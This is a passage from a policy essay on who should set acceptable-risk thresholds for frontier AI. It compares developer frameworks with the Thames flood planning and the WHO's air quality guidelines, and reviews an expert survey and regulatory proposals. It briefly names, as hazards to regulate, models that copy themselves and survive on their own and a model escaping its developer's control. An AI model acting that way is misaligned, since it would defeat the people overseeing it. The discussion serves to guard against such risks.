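*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) recommends adaptive methods from climate policy, but also describes advantages of open-ended standards that do not specify in advance exactly what information would trigger regulatory action. AI may cause harm in ways that nobody has listed. Mengesha's example is a cyber attack that disables a biological laboratory's safety systems, which falls between the separate triggers for cyber attacks and biological weapons.

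But discretion is also easiest to abuse when a company is close to a limit and a lot of money depends on the decision. Regulators could get most of the benefit of both approaches if they could tighten a limit at any time for a reason they had not foreseen, but loosen it only if a named condition had been met.

The remaining danger is that someone will loosen a limit because a model is about to cross it. Anthropic has a mild rule against this for its roadmap, saying it will "strive to avoid" weakening goals simply because it cannot achieve them. Two earlier changes show why a firmer rule would help. In 2024 the company downgraded its threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive on their own to a "checkpoint". Reaching it leads to more testing and faster preparation of stronger safeguards, but no longer triggers those safeguards automatically. In May 2025 Anthropic stopped requiring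 its ASL-3 security standard to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders, and later that month it applied the standard for the first time. It gave reasons for both changes. For the second, it argued that the main danger came from large numbers of people getting past a model's filters, and that few employees would be able to steal a model. That may well be correct, but when a company weakens a standard so soon before applying it, outsiders cannot easily tell whether its reasons are sound or just convenient.

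Under a firmer rule, no loosening would apply to a model already in training, or to any model for six months after the announcement. A developer could still correct a mistaken threshold, but could not benefit from the correction straight away. If a threshold were badly worded, as Anthropic's was for automated research, the company would have to keep following it for half a year and might delay a harmless model. That seems acceptable, because the company can avoid the problem by looking for mistakes early.

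### How London plans for a rising sea

Flood planners have used triggers like these for years, in an approach called adaptive pathways. They draw up several sequences of measures, work out the conditions under which each measure would no longer be enough, and watch for signs that those conditions are approaching. They can then postpone expensive decisions without being caught unprepared.

England's Environment Agency published such a plan for the Thames Estuary in 2012. Nobody knew how far the sea would rise by 2100, so the agency planned for about 90 centimetres and made the plan adaptable to as much as 2.7 metres. Its options included raising the river walls, improving the existing Thames Barrier and building a new barrier. The agency monitors ten indicators, including sea level and the condition of the defences, and reviews the plan regularly. In 2023 it brought forward the deadline for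 raising the defences upstream of the barrier from 2065 to 2050.

The most useful idea for AI is planners' practice of counting backwards from when they will need a defence. If a new flood barrier takes 30 years to plan and build, the trigger for starting it has to come at least 30 years before the water gets too high. Anthropic completed its automated system for testing its filters almost eight months after announcing the goal. Suppose a similar safeguard also takes eight months, and a dangerous ability doubles every four months. The ability will double twice while the developer builds the safeguard, so work has to start when a model reaches a quarter of the dangerous level. A trigger at 90% of that level would leave the developer less than three weeks.

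Planners on the Thames have two advantages over AI regulators. The sea rises by millimetres a year, so acting on a trigger a year late does little damage. The people who read the tide gauges also have no financial interest in low readings, whereas AI developers run many of the tests that would set off their own triggers. Regulators could compensate by setting triggers earlier than the calculation suggests and by having someone other than the developers run the most important tests.

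## Who should set the levels

An AI developer usually estimates the risk of its own model, sets the limit on that risk and decides whether the model meets it. For air pollution, different people do these three jobs, and none of them sells the product that causes the harm.

### How the WHO divides the work

For its 2021 air quality guidelines, the WHO formed a steering group of its own staff, which planned the project and chose the other experts. A systematic review team found and pooled the studies. A guideline development group, which had 26 members over the course of the project, chose the questions at the start and later set the guideline values. Specialists in research methods advised the group, outside reviewers commented, and a WHO committee that checks all the organisation's guidelines had to approve the document.

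The development group tried to decide by consensus. If that failed, a view needed the support of at least 90% of members, so three dissenters out of 26 could block it. All experts declared their interests, including intellectual ones such as a public position on the question, and the WHO did not have to exclude anyone.

The WHO invited about 100 individual experts to review the work, and 65 contributed. It also invited 72 organisations, and 14 commented on the draft. These included Concawe, a research body funded by European oil refiners, as well as environmental lawyers and a federation of patients with allergies and lung disease. The development group had to address their comments, but the organisations had no vote on the values.

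Governments then decide whether to turn the values into law. WHO lists questions they must settle, including which people most need protection, how much risk and cost the public will accept, and whether anyone can comply. Its values come from studies of general populations, so a country with many elderly or sick people might want a stricter limit. WHO describes setting a legal standard as a political decision.

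### What the division protects against

This arrangement makes it harder to adjust the evidence to suit a preferred policy. A finance minister who thinks clean air costs too much can adopt a weaker limit, but cannot easily make the WHO's experts report that dirty air is harmless. The minister has to defend the gap between that limit and the WHO's guideline value. The experts do not have to guess what a government can afford.

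The WHO has not always worked this way. In 2007, the health researchers Oxman, Lavis and Fretheim interviewed directors of WHO departments and found that the organisation rarely used systematic reviews to develop recommendations. It relied heavily on subject specialists, with little input from experts in methods or from the people its advice would affect. The WHO created its guidelines review committee that year.

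A second dispute concerned financial conflicts of interest. In 2010, an investigation in the medical journal BMJ reported that scientists who had helped write the WHO's advice on pandemic influenza had also done paid work for companies that made flu drugs, and that the WHO had not disclosed this publicly. The WHO's director-general denied that commercial interests had influenced her decisions. An independent review later found no evidence of wrongdoing but criticised the lack of disclosure. The 2021 air guidelines summarise the experts' declared interests.

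The separation in the air guidelines is still incomplete. Gerard Hoek, who co-wrote the review on particles and deaths, also served in one of the working groups that developed the methods. Several members of the development group had published major air pollution studies, so they had a professional stake in how the panel judged such research. Excluding all such researchers would have left a panel that knew little about the subject. The published calculations are a better safeguard than exclusion because critics can check them.

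### Who does these jobs for AI

| Job | Air pollution | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Review the evidence | A team commissioned by the WHO | Developers for their own models, and the International AI Safety Report for the whole field |
| Recommend a limit | The guideline development group | Developers |
| Check the reasoning | Outside reviewers and a WHO committee | Reviewers who usually depend on the developer for access |
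| Decide how much risk to accept | Governments | Developers |
| Enforce the limit | Governments and courts | The European Commission and some American states, mainly by holding developers to their own frameworks |

No public body in this field has a mandate to recommend an acceptable level of risk. The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises developers that define their own risk tiers. The Commission can change the training compute threshold above which the law presumes that a model poses systemic risk, but this threshold determines which developers have extra duties and does not limit how much risk they may create.

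The International AI Safety Report summarises research but does not make policy recommendations. The UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI in 2025 and asked it for yearly reports that are relevant to policy but "non-prescriptive". Both resemble the WHO's review team, but neither has a counterpart to the WHO group that turns the team's findings into a guideline value.

National AI institutes are closer to having the necessary skills. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models but is not a regulator. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, can help develop voluntary guidelines, so it could perhaps propose a limit, but the role the government gave it in 2025 does not include this. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) argues that independent overseers should help set the thresholds as well as test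 models. It points out that food and drug manufacturers are not allowed to be the only judges of whether their products are safe.

### What experts thought in 2024

The first survey on AI thresholds, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), found little support for leaving developers to set them. Of the 379 people invited, 268 belonged to the OECD's network of AI experts and 111 were researchers outside it. In September and October 2024, 166 of those invited rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

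| Who should set thresholds | Average score |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |
| AI companies for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Governments and AI companies | −0.03 |
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |

The experts rejected both companies and governments as sole decision-makers, but they objected much more strongly to companies. The statement that conflicts of interest can influence the process scored 1.54, second in the survey only to the statement that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56). The experts also worried that companies would play down risks to stay below a limit (1.44).

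They were much less sure how to justify a level. Relying on expert opinion scored 0.63, borrowing limits from other industries 0.61 and cost-benefit analysis 0.59. Using the risks that people accept in everyday life scored −0.02. The experts also tended to agree that limits from other industries might not apply to AI (0.82), so their modest support for borrowing them is hard to interpret. The average score was zero on whether exceeding a risk limit should automatically prevent a release, mainly because participants distrusted current risk estimates.

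Participants agreed more on the structure of the limits. They supported an upper limit above which risk is unacceptable (1.25) and a lower one below which developers don't need to do anything more (0.91). Between the two, they wanted developers to add safeguards unless the cost was grossly disproportionate (0.90), as British nuclear regulators require. A panel could therefore agree on how its limits should work long before it agreed on the numbers.

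These results come from a fairly narrow group. Only 116 people finished the survey, and about 61% of those who gave a location lived in the United States, Britain or France. Schuett and colleagues found that people in the private sector were less supportive of requiring companies to notify an independent public body, but the averages for that sector are all multiples of one twelfth, so that group may have included as few as 12 people. The survey also had no question about whether thresholds were the right tool, which may have made them seem more popular than they are. A parallel public consultation had only 45 participants.

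The survey predates the EU's Code of Practice and Anthropic's decision to drop its implied promise to pause. No later survey appears to have repeated its questions.

### Developers set levels and outsiders review them

The case for letting developers set the levels is that they know their models best and can respond fastest. A company can change a limit within days of discovering a new ability, while a legislature may take years. Developers also see their models before anyone else does, so they will make some of the earliest decisions under any system.

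The Republican leadership in Congress has preferred this approach. *AIPolitics 29* (Saunders, 2026) reports that in September House Speaker Mike Johnson said AI companies had a responsibility to make their products safe and opposed a moratorium. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that later that month leading developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves.

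So far, developers have defined the levels poorly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores every company it assessed below 25% on defining risk tolerances. Outside reviewers can show that a company has missed its own target, but they cannot make a weak target stricter.

Reviewers also depend on what the company shows them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said of the company's own risk reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", and gave this as a reason to have independent evaluators inside the company (Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). But there may be too few evaluators. *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, 2026) reports that outside testers are struggling with the pace of development and the rising cost of computing power.

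In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a stronger form of review in which developers would have to hire at least one evaluator with no other financial ties to them. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* explains that a system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop companies from choosing the most lenient one. This is an improvement, but the evaluator would still need a risk tolerance level to check against.

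OpenAI published its proposal eight days before Anthropic's. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the evaluator in OpenAI's proposal could not block a release, whereas Anthropic wanted the government to be able to block or reverse one. The institute adds that policymakers would still have to build much of OpenAI's system, including defining its thresholds.

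### A standards body

A standards body could write one set of limits for the whole industry. This would address the problem that led Anthropic to weaken its policy, since a careful company would no longer be the only one following a strict rule. A permanent technical committee could also update the limits more often than a legislature could, and governments could adopt them as law, as they do with the WHO's values.

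National AI institutes could form the core of such a body. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that these institutes work together on guidelines for managing the risks of automated AI research and on ways to verify compliance. Developers would find it harder to dismiss a limit as one government's preference if several institutes recommended it.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026) also calls for shared safety standards. It proposes that developers show their safeguards are sufficient before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, reports that OpenAI would measure progress partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Downes sees the proposal as an elaborate way of setting no limits. This criticism may be unfair to the demand for safeguards,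 but better text prediction is a poor measure of harm, and a shared standard based on it would need a separate argument about risk.

Developers would probably dominate a standards body, which is its main weakness. They employ many of the people who understand frontier models and can afford to send them to every meeting. Newman and colleagues say that existing cross-industry initiatives do not necessarily count as independent, because leading developers provide nearly all their funding. The WHO's approach to industry would partly solve this. Developers could submit evidence and comment on drafts, but only people without a financial stake would vote on the limit. Finding enough of these voters would be harder than it was for air pollution, since many leading AI researchers work for developers or own shares in them.

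### A regulator that can block a model

A regulator could enforce a limit against a developer that did not want to follow it. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, its June framework, proposed giving officials the power to stop or discourage the release of any model with a significant chance of causing a catastrophe. In November, Amodei went further and outlined a law based on five principles:

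1. Developers would assess the risks each time they began to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or testers they license, would test frontier models.
3. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the same access as employees.
4. The waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days would become law, and an agency could lengthen it.
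5. The law would slow the most advanced development so that safety work could keep up.

The government could also stop a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was "unacceptable". It would have to follow a defined procedure to avoid arbitrary or secret decisions. Covering training and internal use matters because a model can cause harm before release, for example if someone steals it or it escapes its developer's control.

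Amodei's outline lets the regulator decide what is unacceptable but doesn't set a number for that decision. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) thinks contested judgements are unavoidable given the current science. He still prefers to leave them to the government, because he does not trust companies to weigh the public's risks against the benefits of their own work.

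The agency's freedom to lengthen the waiting period could also matter more than the period's initial length. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of only about two months, with wide uncertainty. He thinks reaching very low risk would probably require years of slower development and an agreement with China, which no American regulator could impose alone.

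### Sacks's objection

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, calls the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would shape the rules to keep out competitors. He argues that fixed costs burden small companies more. If compliance costs $20 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue spends 0.04% of it, but one with $50 million spends 40%. Sacks adds that such rules do not suit the many small, customised models that businesses now use.

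Sacks had made a related objection in October to a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill treated any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations as frontier AI, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports his view that this threshold would eventually affect much smaller companies. He is probably right if the threshold stays fixed, because more companies can afford that much computation as it gets cheaper.

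A revenue cut-off would solve part of the problem. At $500 million, as in California's law, the same $20 million would be at most 4% of a covered company's revenue. But a small company can also release a dangerous model, and VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry particularly about models that people can download and modify. A regulator could exempt small companies from most of the paperwork but still require tests of any model with a named dangerous ability.

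Other parts of Amodei's outline do not fit the accusation well. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his view that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that following the federal rules should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company seeking favourable rules would normally want the opposite on both points. But a regulator could still be captured later, after years of relying on developers for data and staff. The WHO's division of roles suggests a safeguard in which a separate body recommends the limit publicly, so that the regulator has to explain any departure from it.

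A law of this kind also faces political obstacles. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, and *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that the party's leaders want to act on AI. But in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026), who favours lighter rules, points out that a bill would have to survive a presidential veto. Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds majority in each house. A narrower law may have a better chance. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a July proposal to require audits and transparency reports from frontier developers.

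### Public panels

Experts can estimate how likely a harm is, but they have no special authority to decide how much of it other people should bear. A public panel could address that question. Organisers might select 100 people at random, pay them to attend for several weekends, and let them question developers, scientists and critics. The members would have no product to sell, and unlike survey respondents, they would have time to learn what a one in a million chance means and to change their minds.

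Participants in the 2024 survey gave this idea limited support. Input from academic institutions scored 1.43, from the people most affected by the risks 1.04, and from the general public 0.66. Some participants doubted that people without technical knowledge could contribute much. Their doubt is a good reason not to ask a panel which test score makes a model dangerous, but a weaker reason not to ask whether a faster cure for a disease would justify a small chance of a pandemic, because technical knowledge does not settle that question.

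The larger problem is that the panel's organisers can strongly influence its conclusions, because they choose the witnesses and the wording. A developer that paid for the panel, for example, could present strict limits mainly as lost medical progress. A panel in one country also cannot consent on behalf of people elsewhere. Its conclusions would be most useful as advice to an elected government, which could reject them but would have to say why.

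### Making the division work for AI

The four proposals can be combined, because they mostly concern different jobs. Developers could supply the evidence, a network of national institutes could review it and recommend a limit, public panels could advise on which risks are worth taking, and governments could set and enforce the final limit. Within the network, different people should review the evidence and recommend the limit, and neither group should include current employees of a developer.

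Two of the WHO's practices would have to change. Its air guidelines took about five years to produce, and in that time AI developers would replace every model studied. An AI panel would need permanent members and staff so that it could publish a new edition each year. The 90% rule would also be a problem because forecasters disagree by a factor of hundreds about the chance of a major outbreak. The panel could instead adopt a limit by a simple majority and publish the number each dissenter preferred, with reasons. A government choosing a stricter or looser limit would then know how much expert support that limit had.
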